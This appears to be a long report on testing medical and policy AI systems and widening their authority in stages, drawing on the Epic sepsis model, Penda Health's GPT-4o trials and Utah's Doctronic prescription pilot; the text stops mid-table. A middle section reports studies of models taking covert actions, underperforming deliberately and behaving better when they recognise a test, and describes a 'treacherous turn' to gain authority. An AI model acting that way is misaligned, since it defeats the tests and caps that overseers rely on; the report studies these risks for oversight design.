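Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff if the risk was high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In results published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

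Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert level the researchers studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases. Only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could have helped most in those cases.

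Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at about the time they recognised it. This is a specification error, and testing against the same definition would not have revealed it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins.

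Later checks of this version at other hospitals found AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

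*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version beat the old one at every site, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. But when each site set the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That level was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

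Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new model saves lives. They also tested it after it went live, when an alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that their definition of sepsis relied on. The recorded rate of sepsis did not rise, which suggests this effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

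### Simulations and silent trials

A simulator can test a system on a thousand overdoses or a flu pandemic in an afternoon, but its patients behave only as its builders thought patients would. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests with simulated patients did not predict how poorly members of the public would do when using language models. When the models received a full description of a medical scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models to work through the scenarios identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

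A silent trial runs the system on real patients' data instead of invented cases, but nobody acts on its recommendations. Test results may arrive late, in the wrong field, or not at all, and no patient is harmed if the system handles them badly. Staff can also learn how often the system disagrees with them.

Judging those disagreements is harder, because the hospital still sees only what happened under the doctors' decisions. If the system predicts that a patient will collapse, and a doctor who has not seen the prediction gives fluids in time to prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. The system also never has to deal with the results of its own first decision, because the patient received the treatment the doctor chose.

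### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Only a trial that gives the system to some patients and not others can settle whether it helps them. The most thorough published series of tests on a language model in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a visit's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the model's comments to the officer, who makes every decision.

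Penda's own quality team audited 100 early cases in 2024 and found no unsafe advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then had physicians review 1,469 records from later that year. The physicians judged 99% of the responses consistent with local guidelines, but found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. About a third of these were major concerns. In 67 cases, some harmful advice reached the officers' final notes, although follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. In 118 other cases, the tool helped an officer reduce a danger in the original notes.

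The officers had rejected the harmful advice in the remaining 48 cases. If the system had decided alone, all 115 harmful recommendations would have taken effect, so a system's good safety record as an adviser does not show that it would be safe with more authority.

For the next version, Penda made the tool run automatically and interrupt officers only when it detected a serious problem. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians who either had the tool or did not. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study,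 but the physicians who rated the visits were independent. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits, the reduction in treatment errors grew to 22%. This discrepancy is a reason to be careful with evaluations in which one model grades another.

Better notes and fewer apparent errors are still proxies for patient outcomes. The most rigorous test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by experts.

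| Result | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 patients | 17 patients |

These raw figures for treatment failure slightly favour ordinary care, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the tool may help a little or not at all. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and chose more appropriate treatment plans, but they identified fewer patients at risk of diabetes.

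Reviewers linked none of the deaths or admissions to the tool. Experts also examined 1,000 of its most serious alerts and rated 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe. They thought the officers had responded wrongly to 716 of the alerts, usually by following good advice only partly or not at all. A system with more authority might therefore have done more good as well as more harm.

The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who has learned something from the tool cannot forget it for the next patient. Randomising officers makes a trial less informative than its size suggests. Each officer in the trial treated about 94 patients. If 1% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between officers, the effective sample size would be the number of patients divided by 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, or about 5,000. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions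 would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

A trial must also measure an outcome that the system can plausibly affect. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that the outcomes easiest to attribute to a language model tend to matter less to patients than mortality, which has many other causes. Some trials avoid this problem by testing narrower tasks. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), for example, Tao, Zhou and colleagues tested a chatbot for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Such trials are useful, but they are not evidence about a system that chooses treatments.

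### How many clean cases are enough

It is tempting to treat a test without any serious harm as proof of safety. If the system seriously harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

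Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to the health service from the previous section, whose system makes 100,000 treatment decisions a day.

| Cases without serious harm | Highest harm rate not ruled out | People harmed per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

Doctors review 250 cases in Utah's prescription pilot. If none ends in serious harm, that can rule out a very dangerous system, but a fairly dangerous one could still pass. Ruling out a serious-harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without serious harm, or about 47,000 if one case does end in serious harm.

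The rule of three applies only to harms that the reviewers would recognise, and Penda's audit shows how this can mislead. The audit found no unsafe advice in 99 usable cases, which put the upper limit on the rate at about 3%, yet the later review found harmful advice in 7.8% of records. If the true rate had been 7.8% all along, the chance of a clean audit would have been about 1 in 3,000, so bad luck is not a believable explanation. The two reviews drew on different cases and different judges. If Penda's team would have flagged only what the physicians called major concerns, which appeared in 2.5% of records, the chance of a clean audit rises to about 8%.

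The limit also holds only if future patients resemble the tested ones. If just 300 of 30,000 clean cases involve children, the limit for children is 1%, and a flaw that affects only them could be a hundred times as common among them as the overall figure suggests. Specification errors often affect only some patients, because a missing constraint matters only for those who needed it.

Finally, the system must behave the same way after deployment. Penda designed its tool so that staff can easily swap in a different model, but the old model's count of clean cases doesn't apply to the new one. Ueda and colleagues make a similar point about systems that keep learning after approval, because the certificate may not cover the system that treats patients a year later.

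### Testing public policy

A ministry has far fewer cases to test a system on than a hospital does. If a town adopts a new benefit rule, its 50,000 residents share the same employers, landlords and officials, so they are closer to one trial than to 50,000. If ten towns try the rule without a disaster, the chance of disaster in the next town could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The results may also take so long to appear that the ministry has replaced the system before anyone can judge it.

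People also respond to a rule once they know about it. A benefit that ends at a certain income gives some people a reason to work fewer hours, whereas a patient's pneumonia does not change because a model is used to detect it. A system trained on records from before the rule existed may have no examples of how people respond to it.

A local pilot can reveal administrative problems, such as confusing letters, and it limits the damage. But its results may not hold when the policy becomes national. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues demonstrated this in an unusually careful experiment, published in 2013, on help for young, educated jobseekers in France. They randomly decided what share of the jobseekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose which jobseekers would receive the offer.

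After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than those who weren't. Comparing the 235 areas showed that some of this gain came at the expense of jobseekers without help, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary pilot would not have detected this, so the programme would have looked like a success. In a hypothetical town with 100 vacancies and 200 applicants, a programme that helps half the applicants could raise the number of jobs they get from 50 to 60. They would then be 20 percentage points more likely to have a job than the other applicants, although no more people would be working. The French programme's gains also faded, and the researchers concluded that it had very little net benefit.

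When governments cannot introduce a policy everywhere at once, they can use the same method, drawing lots to decide which regions go first. This is fair and gives a real comparison, but the comparison ends when the last region joins. Few governments would withhold a school reform from half the country for a generation to measure its results. Some policies, such as a central bank's interest rate, can't vary by region.

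Simulators can estimate some effects of a policy before it is adopted. EUROMOD, a model of taxes and benefits in EU countries, applies proposed rules to survey data on real households and calculates who would gain or lose. In its basic form it assumes that people keep the same jobs and hours, so it estimates a rule's first effects better than its later ones. A ministry could ask several teams to build simulators with different assumptions about behaviour, and rely only on results that appear in all of them. It should not let the system being tested build the only simulator.

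Ministries could also run a version of the silent trial. The system would record sealed forecasts of what the government's own policies will do, and independent officials would open them after a few years. That would test its understanding of the economy, but not whether its goals are sound.

### When the system recognises a test

The statistics above assume that a system behaves the same way in testing as it would afterwards. Very capable systems may behave differently, because they can detect that they are being tested.

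In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI on covert actions, such as hiding information from users or deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against this behaviour. The share of tests with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, references to possibly being in a test also became more common in the models' written reasoning. When the researchers varied a model's belief that it was being tested, covert actions became rarer with that belief and more common without it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

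When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had seen no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not consider the results strong evidence either way.

None of these experiments involved patients or policy, and a model can behave better in tests without planning anything. Whatever the reason, the better behaviour weakens the statistical evidence. Suppose a system recognises 90% of 30,000 test cases as tests and behaves especially well in them. Only the other 3,000, which the evaluators could not pick out, show its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

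One way to keep a system from behaving well only during tests is to make tests indistinguishable from real work. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which this works because a misaligned system either eventually reveals that it is misaligned or behaves well permanently, since any task could be a test. The result requires many tests and a system with imperfect memory, but a superintelligence might remember a great deal. Silent trials help because the patients are real, but a system that follows the same patient for a week could notice that nobody carries out its orders. In a controlled trial the orders do take effect, but a system could still behave well throughout and wait for wider authority, which Ueda and colleagues call a "treacherous turn".

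Even an honest system would be hard to validate. The physicians who reviewed Penda's tool knew more medicine than the officers it advised, so they could tell good advice from bad. Nobody would have that advantage over a superintelligence. If it recommended an unheard-of drug combination and every expert objected, they might have spotted a dangerous mistake or failed to understand a discovery. Trials are valuable here because they measure what happens to patients, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. But an ethics committee would first have to approve the trial based on reasoning its members couldn't check.

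### What other methods can add today

Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to find out how it reaches its output. Their methods can already expose particular faults. Zech and colleagues' heat maps pointed to the labels on the X-rays, and Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found signals that external tests alone would have missed. But researchers can't yet fully explain a large model's reasoning, so a model could have a harmful goal even if they find no sign of one.

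Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program always has a certain property, and it works well for small, precisely defined software. A hospital could prove that the program between the AI system and the pharmacy never passes on a dose above a fixed maximum, however clever the system is. The proof would not protect against a wrong weight in the patient's record, or a permitted dose of the wrong drug. Ueda and colleagues hope that such methods could one day guarantee that a medical superintelligence never recommends anything that increases predicted harm. That guarantee would be only as good as the predictions, and nobody can currently prove anything so broad about a large language model.

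A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a specific use, with each claim tied to its supporting evidence. Regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and makers of health software in England must already write them. The format is useful mainly because it exposes gaps. For example, a reviewer who reads "the system will not harm children" can ask how many of the test cases involved children.

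In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several kinds of argument that a developer could use in a safety case for advanced AI. The developer might argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The first argument suits a program that only renews prescriptions. It would be hard to make for a superintelligence that runs a health service, since such a system would be chosen for how much it can do. The argument that the system is trustworthy needs evidence about its goals that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can yet provide. For now, an approver would have to rely mostly on the argument about outside controls, and should grant only as much authority as people could take back if the tests turned out to be wrong.

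## Limiting the system's reach and widening it in stages

A system can do well in every trial and still have a flawed goal. An approver can limit the damage by giving the system only a few decisions at first and adding more as evidence accumulates.

### What a misaligned system could do

Fudenberg and Liang also use their model of a misleading medical adviser to work out how much influence to give a system that may be misaligned. Doctors give the system a new attribute of each patient, and it reports success rates for the treatment in each of the resulting groups that match the doctors' records. The doctors then treat everyone in groups with a reported success rate of at least 50%.

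Treating a patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it does not, and leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. In the earlier example, the treatment helps 40 of every 100 patients, and the attribute happens to separate those 40 perfectly from the other 60.

| Adviser | Patients treated | Helped | Treated for nothing | Average per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
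| Aligned system | 40 | 40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Misaligned system | 60 | 0 | 60 | −0.60 |

Without the system, the doctors do best to treat nobody, because treating all 100 patients would average −0.20. If the approver puts the probability of misalignment at *m*, using the system is worth

0.40 × (1 − *m*) − 0.60 × *m* = 0.40 − *m*

on average, so it is better than having no system only if *m* is below 40%. Nobody can currently measure *m* for a superintelligence.

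### Capping the system's reach

The doctors can reduce the possible loss by choosing an attribute that few patients have. Suppose the treatment helps 25 of every 100 patients, and only one of the 100 has the attribute. The system can report that the treatment works for that one patient. It cannot get the other 99 treated, because it would have to report that the treatment helps at least half of them, and the records contain only 25 successes. The doctors therefore treat at most 1% of patients, which limits the harm from a misaligned system but also gives up most of the benefit of an aligned one.

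For a treatment that helps fewer than half of patients, let *p* be the share it helps and *q* the share that the attribute singles out. The system can get the remaining patients treated only if half of them, (1 − *q*)/2, is no more than *p*. The cap therefore holds as long as

*q* < 1 − 2*p*

When the treatment helps 25% of patients, the attribute can single out almost half of them before the cap fails. When it helps 40%, the limit is 20%, and at 50% no cap of this kind holds.

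Crossing the limit even slightly can more than double the possible loss. With a 40% success rate, if an attribute singles out 19 of 100 patients, the worst possible average is −0.19. If it singles out 21, the system can report that the treatment helps 40 of the other 79, which is just over half, and the doctors will treat all 79. In the worst case, the treatment would have helped all 21 untreated patients, so it helps only 19 of the 79 and fails the other 60, and the average drops to −0.41. An approver should therefore not assume that a slightly wider grant of authority carries only slightly more risk.

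A health service could start with decisions where past records strongly favor one option. If a treatment helps more than two-thirds of patients, doctors would normally give it to everyone, and the cap limits how many patients the system can wrongly deny the treatment.

In the model, at a success rate of 25%, each extra patient the system can influence raises the best-case gain and the worst-case loss by the same amount. An approver who cares only about the average outcome should therefore give the system full reach if it is more likely to be aligned than misaligned, and none otherwise. A 1% cap suits someone who refuses to risk a larger loss whatever the odds, or who expects to learn something from the first 1%. The model has no second round in which anyone could learn, so widening authority in stages needs a separate justification.

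### What the model leaves out

The −0.60 figure is a worst case, because the model assumes a system that maximizes harm. A system with a specification error would usually do less harm, since it harms patients only when that raises its score.

Other assumptions make the cap look safer than it would be. The model covers a single treatment, but a system that could misdirect 1% of patients on each of 50 treatments could in theory mistreat half of all patients. The model also counts every wrong treatment as −1, whether the result is a wasted tablet or a death. Finally, it assumes that the past records are right, since the doctors use them to reject impossible claims. If a hospital's records measure a proxy, such as whether a patient came back, a report can match them and still be wrong about health.

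The doctors in the model also have complete control over what the system knows and how it influences them. But a superintelligence might infer an attribute they had withheld, for example by guessing from a patient's postcode and shopping habits that she is pregnant. It might also persuade doctors in conversation to treat patients outside its group. A cap on the system's reach works only if the barriers enforcing it hold against the most capable system anyone connects to them.

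### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-documented attempt to widen an AI system's medical authority in stages is in Utah. In 2024 the state legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, applied to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title.

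The system may renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Patients first prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It must refer the patient to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

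The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In the first phase, humans review the system's decisions. From the second phase on, it decides alone, because a patient may already have taken the tablets by the time the doctor reads the file.

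The drug list and the ban on new prescriptions limit the harm a mistake can do, and they still apply after doctors reduce their oversight. But even if all 1,250 patients in the first two phases came through without serious harm, the rule of three from the previous section would still allow a serious harm rate of up to 0.24%, or 240 people in every 100,000. The sampling in the third phase could also easily miss harmful renewals. If ten of the 1,000 renewals in a month were harmful, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about 65%.

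Another weakness of the original count of 250 was that it covered all drugs together. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots, and a mistake with most of these five can cause serious bleeding. If patients had requested every drug equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for one of the five.

Accounts differ on how many renewals doctors must review in the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the figure in the signed agreement is 250 patients in total. The state later adopted the stricter rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. If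 the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list leaves the first phase.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 9%. They thought 69% of the referrals were appropriate and the rest overcautious.

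For every 1,000 requests, this comes to roughly the following.

| What the system did | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 |

The agreement rate is therefore 91% for renewals alone but about 85% for all requests, so anyone quoting one figure should say which requests it covers. The 87 unnecessary escalations mostly wasted time. The 65 disputed renewals are more serious, because without prior review the pharmacy would have received them before any doctor asked for the missing information. Most might still have been harmless, since a doctor can want a blood test without having found a danger.

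An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors, and it ranked none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

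These results are encouraging, but the doctors judged each request from the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a rash, the reviewing doctor would not know about it and might well agree to the renewal. Agreement is also only a proxy for whether patients stay healthier, which is what matters. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

### The objections and the state's replies

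In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed the letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch, TechTarget reports, and it argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave an example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*: a patient who comes for a renewal mentions a headache, and the clinician has to work out whether the drug is causing it.

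The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the objection to the later phases, in which the system would act before a doctor had reviewed the renewal. The pilot exists to find out whether those later phases are safe.

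Other critics pointed out that the system is not required to have access to a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not that her kidneys have started to fail or that another doctor has diagnosed bipolar disorder, which can make some antidepressants risky. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that such information matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why any decline.

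The officials' main argument was that requiring a record could exclude many of the people who need the service most, since about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider. They also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without seeing a full record, and cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. A pilot could prevent only a small part of those deaths, but refusing renewals also does harm.

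Two of their other arguments are weaker. They said that a full record was less necessary because doctors would review every renewal, but that review ends with the first phase. They also said that the drug list left out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memorandum proposed blood tests for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list, and current laboratory results for those taking three drugs that prevent clots. It would be safer to require the relevant test for each drug that needs one, and to let people without a full record renew the others.

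The memorandum also proposed that patients on the three clot-preventing drugs be required to answer questions about bleeding and see a doctor after about 90 days, and that the system stop renewing short courses of steroids. The office wanted Doctronic to drop a statement in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

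Utah can suspend only its own rules, so the FDA could still step in. In January 2026 the agency took no position and told Politico that the matter was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This removes an immediate obstacle for Doctronic but is not evidence of safety, because the FDA can decline to intervene without reviewing or approving the system.

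### How far the pilot had got by December 2026

Utah's letter in April 2026 and its memorandum in May both placed the pilot in the first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal, although news reports in early 2026 had described a system that renewed prescriptions without doctors. The state's later guidance, online in late October, explained how a group of drugs could move to the second phase but did not announce that any had. The original agreement ran for 12 months, until October 2026, unless the office extended it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme.

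Public evidence therefore confirms only the pilot's first phase, and it is unclear whether the pilot had moved beyond it by December 2026. The published results come from a system whose decisions were reviewed, so they do not show what happens when it decides without review.

By then Utah had approved pilots with stricter terms. One company, Nolla Health, began offering AI-written prescriptions for acne creams and gels in October 2026. Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's can start a treatment, but only with eight medicines applied to the skin. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

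Nolla's agreement also sets pass marks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that to advance, the system must agree with the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to hand the patient to a doctor. Doctronic's original agreement listed what the company would measure, including how often its system agreed with doctors, but set no minimum scores. Doctronic's 91% for renewals would fall short of Nolla's 95%, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

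### Setting thresholds beforehand

The main reason to fix a pass mark before a pilot starts is that everyone involved will later have reasons to accept any result. By then, the company has investors, officials have announced a success, and patients rely on the service. If nobody has set a mark, some people can call a result of 91% a triumph while others call it a warning.

Along with a pass mark, the approver needs to set the number of test cases. Nolla's first stage covers 100 patients, according to HealthDay. A system whose true agreement rate is 91% would have about a 10% chance of agreeing in at least 95 of 100 cases by luck. If the company could try three times with new patients, the chance of passing at least once would rise to about 28%. The hard-stop test has the same problem, with fewer cases. If ten of the 100 patients have a condition that should stop the prescription, a system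 that catches all ten might still miss as many as a quarter of such patients in the long run. The approver should therefore count hard stops separately and add invented cases if too few real ones occur.

The thresholds should cover harms as well as agreement, because a system can agree with doctors in 95% of cases and make a fatal mistake in one of the rest. They should also come with rules for what happens after a failure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that missing a benchmark stops a system from advancing, and that in the newer pilots a severe adverse event sends the system back to full review by doctors. Such rules are easier to apply when everyone has agreed to them in advance.

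A superintelligent system could meet the threshold for a new stage just to gain wider authority. Each stage should therefore be small enough for the institution to survive the worst the system could do at that stage, even if it had behaved well earlier only to gain that authority.

### Changing one thing at a time

An approver can widen a system's authority by letting it make more kinds of decision, cover more people, act with less review, use more information or run on a more capable model. When several of these change at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a problem. Suppose doctors dispute 2% of a system's prescription renewals. Then, in a single month, the state adds ten drugs and stops checking renewals beforehand, and the rate rises to 4%. The new drugs may be harder to judge, or ending the checks may have drawn applications from people who expected a doctor to refuse them, or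 both. The state has to reverse both changes or guess which one to reverse.

Utah's revised rule for Doctronic makes this easier. If cholesterol drugs enter the second phase while clot-preventing drugs stay in the first, officials can compare the two groups over the same months. The drugs and the patients differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it would reveal a sudden problem that appeared only where doctors had stopped reviewing prescriptions beforehand.

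Going slowly delays the system's benefits. If five changes each need three months of evidence, a system that was safe from the start reaches full use more than a year late, and patients it could have helped go without it. An approver can save time by making different changes in different places at once, such as allowing more drugs in one county and reducing review in another. The approver can also waive the rule for a change that only reduces the system's authority, since there is little need to test a new restriction for weeks before imposing it.

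### Retesting after each model update

A pilot tests one version of a system, and its results may not hold for later versions. In a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a company wins approval for a tool and then changes it substantially with less scrutiny, according to TechTarget. This could happen in Utah, where Doctronic's proposal promised to feed clinical outcomes back into the system's training and to update its safety settings regularly. The proposal's phases depend on how many patients the system has handled, so a much-changed version could start in the third phase because an earlier version had reached it.

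The size of the retest after an update should depend on how much the model changed, because repeating the whole pilot every time would be impractical. If patients request 50 renewals a week in one group of drugs, 250 reviewed renewals take five weeks, so a company that updated its model every month would never leave the first phase.

An easy first step is to run the new version on stored requests and compare its decisions with the old version's. If the two differ on 300 of 10,000 requests, doctors need to read only those 300. This would catch a new mistake quickly, but it would miss any mistake that both versions make. It would also miss changes in the questions the system asks, because the stored requests contain only patients' answers to the old questions. The new version should then handle a small share of live cases under full review before it replaces the old one.

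After a large gain in capability, the system should return to the first phase, even if the new version does better on every stored case, because the gain could bring a phase transition like those in the simulator experiments. The same applies if a company replaces the underlying language model with another developer's. If a security flaw needs fixing within hours, the safest course is to install the fix, have doctors again review every renewal before it is issued, and test afterwards.

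### Applying the rules to public policy

A government can limit a policy system's budget, the region it covers or how long its authority lasts. Suppose a ministry wants a system to decide which households receive emergency help with rent, so that fewer families lose their homes. At first the system controls 2% of the national fund, works in three of 30 districts and loses its authority after 18 months.

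| Rule | Budget | Region | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds beforehand | Raise the share to 5% only if evictions fall by a tenth and appeals overturn few refusals | Add districts only if evictions also stay level in neighbouring ones | Renew only if parliament votes for it after seeing the agreed measures |
| Change one thing at a time | Keep the same districts and rules when the budget grows | Keep the same grant per household in new districts | Do not extend the term and widen the powers in one vote |
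| Retest after each update | Return to 2% until the new version has proved itself | Start the new version in one district | Leave the end date unchanged, and update early enough to see results |

Each limit contains only some kinds of harm. A budget limit restrains a system that gives money away but does little to restrain one that takes money from people. Robodebt was supposed to save the government money, so a spending limit would not have protected anyone. A limit on the number of notices would have protected people if the department had decided beforehand not to raise it until nearly everyone in its pilots responded.

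A regional limit works best when the effects stay inside the region. The rent system could reduce evictions in its three districts by helping only tenants who agree to move elsewhere, which is why the threshold in the table includes neighbouring districts. Some policies cannot be usefully limited to a region. For example, a system allowed to trade on national financial markets can cause a crisis wherever it is based.

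With an expiry date, the system loses its authority if parliament does nothing, whereas a majority must vote to end a permanent programme. The date has to leave enough time for results to appear. Eighteen months may be enough to count evictions, but not to judge a school reform. The system's commitments can also outlast its authority. If it signs a ten-year lease on an apartment block in its last month, the ministry will still be paying almost a decade later, so the law should require a minister's approval for any contract that runs past the expiry date.

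## Human oversight, monitoring and withdrawal

Caps, stages and expiry dates limit the harm a system can do before somebody intervenes, but they don't ensure that anybody will. To intervene, an institution needs reviewers who can recognise a bad decision, and it must still be able to do the work itself after switching the system off.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need enough time to form an independent view, and some information that the system did not select. The doctors in Utah's pilot, by contrast, judged each renewal from what the system had asked the patient. Reviewers must also know the field well enough to spot a wrong answer and have the power to refuse it without asking a manager.

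Finally, they must not be penalised for refusing. A hospital can break this condition by accident if it ranks doctors by the number of cases they close per hour, because this penalises everyone who stops to check.

In a hypothetical hospital, a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets ten (1%) wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a case catches 40% of errors, and one who spends ten minutes catches 80%. The third row assumes that the hospital can pick out the 100 riskiest cases and that these contain half the errors.

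| Time per case | Errors caught per day | Errors that take effect | Reviewing time per day | Staff, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 | 6 | 8.3 hours | Just over 1 |
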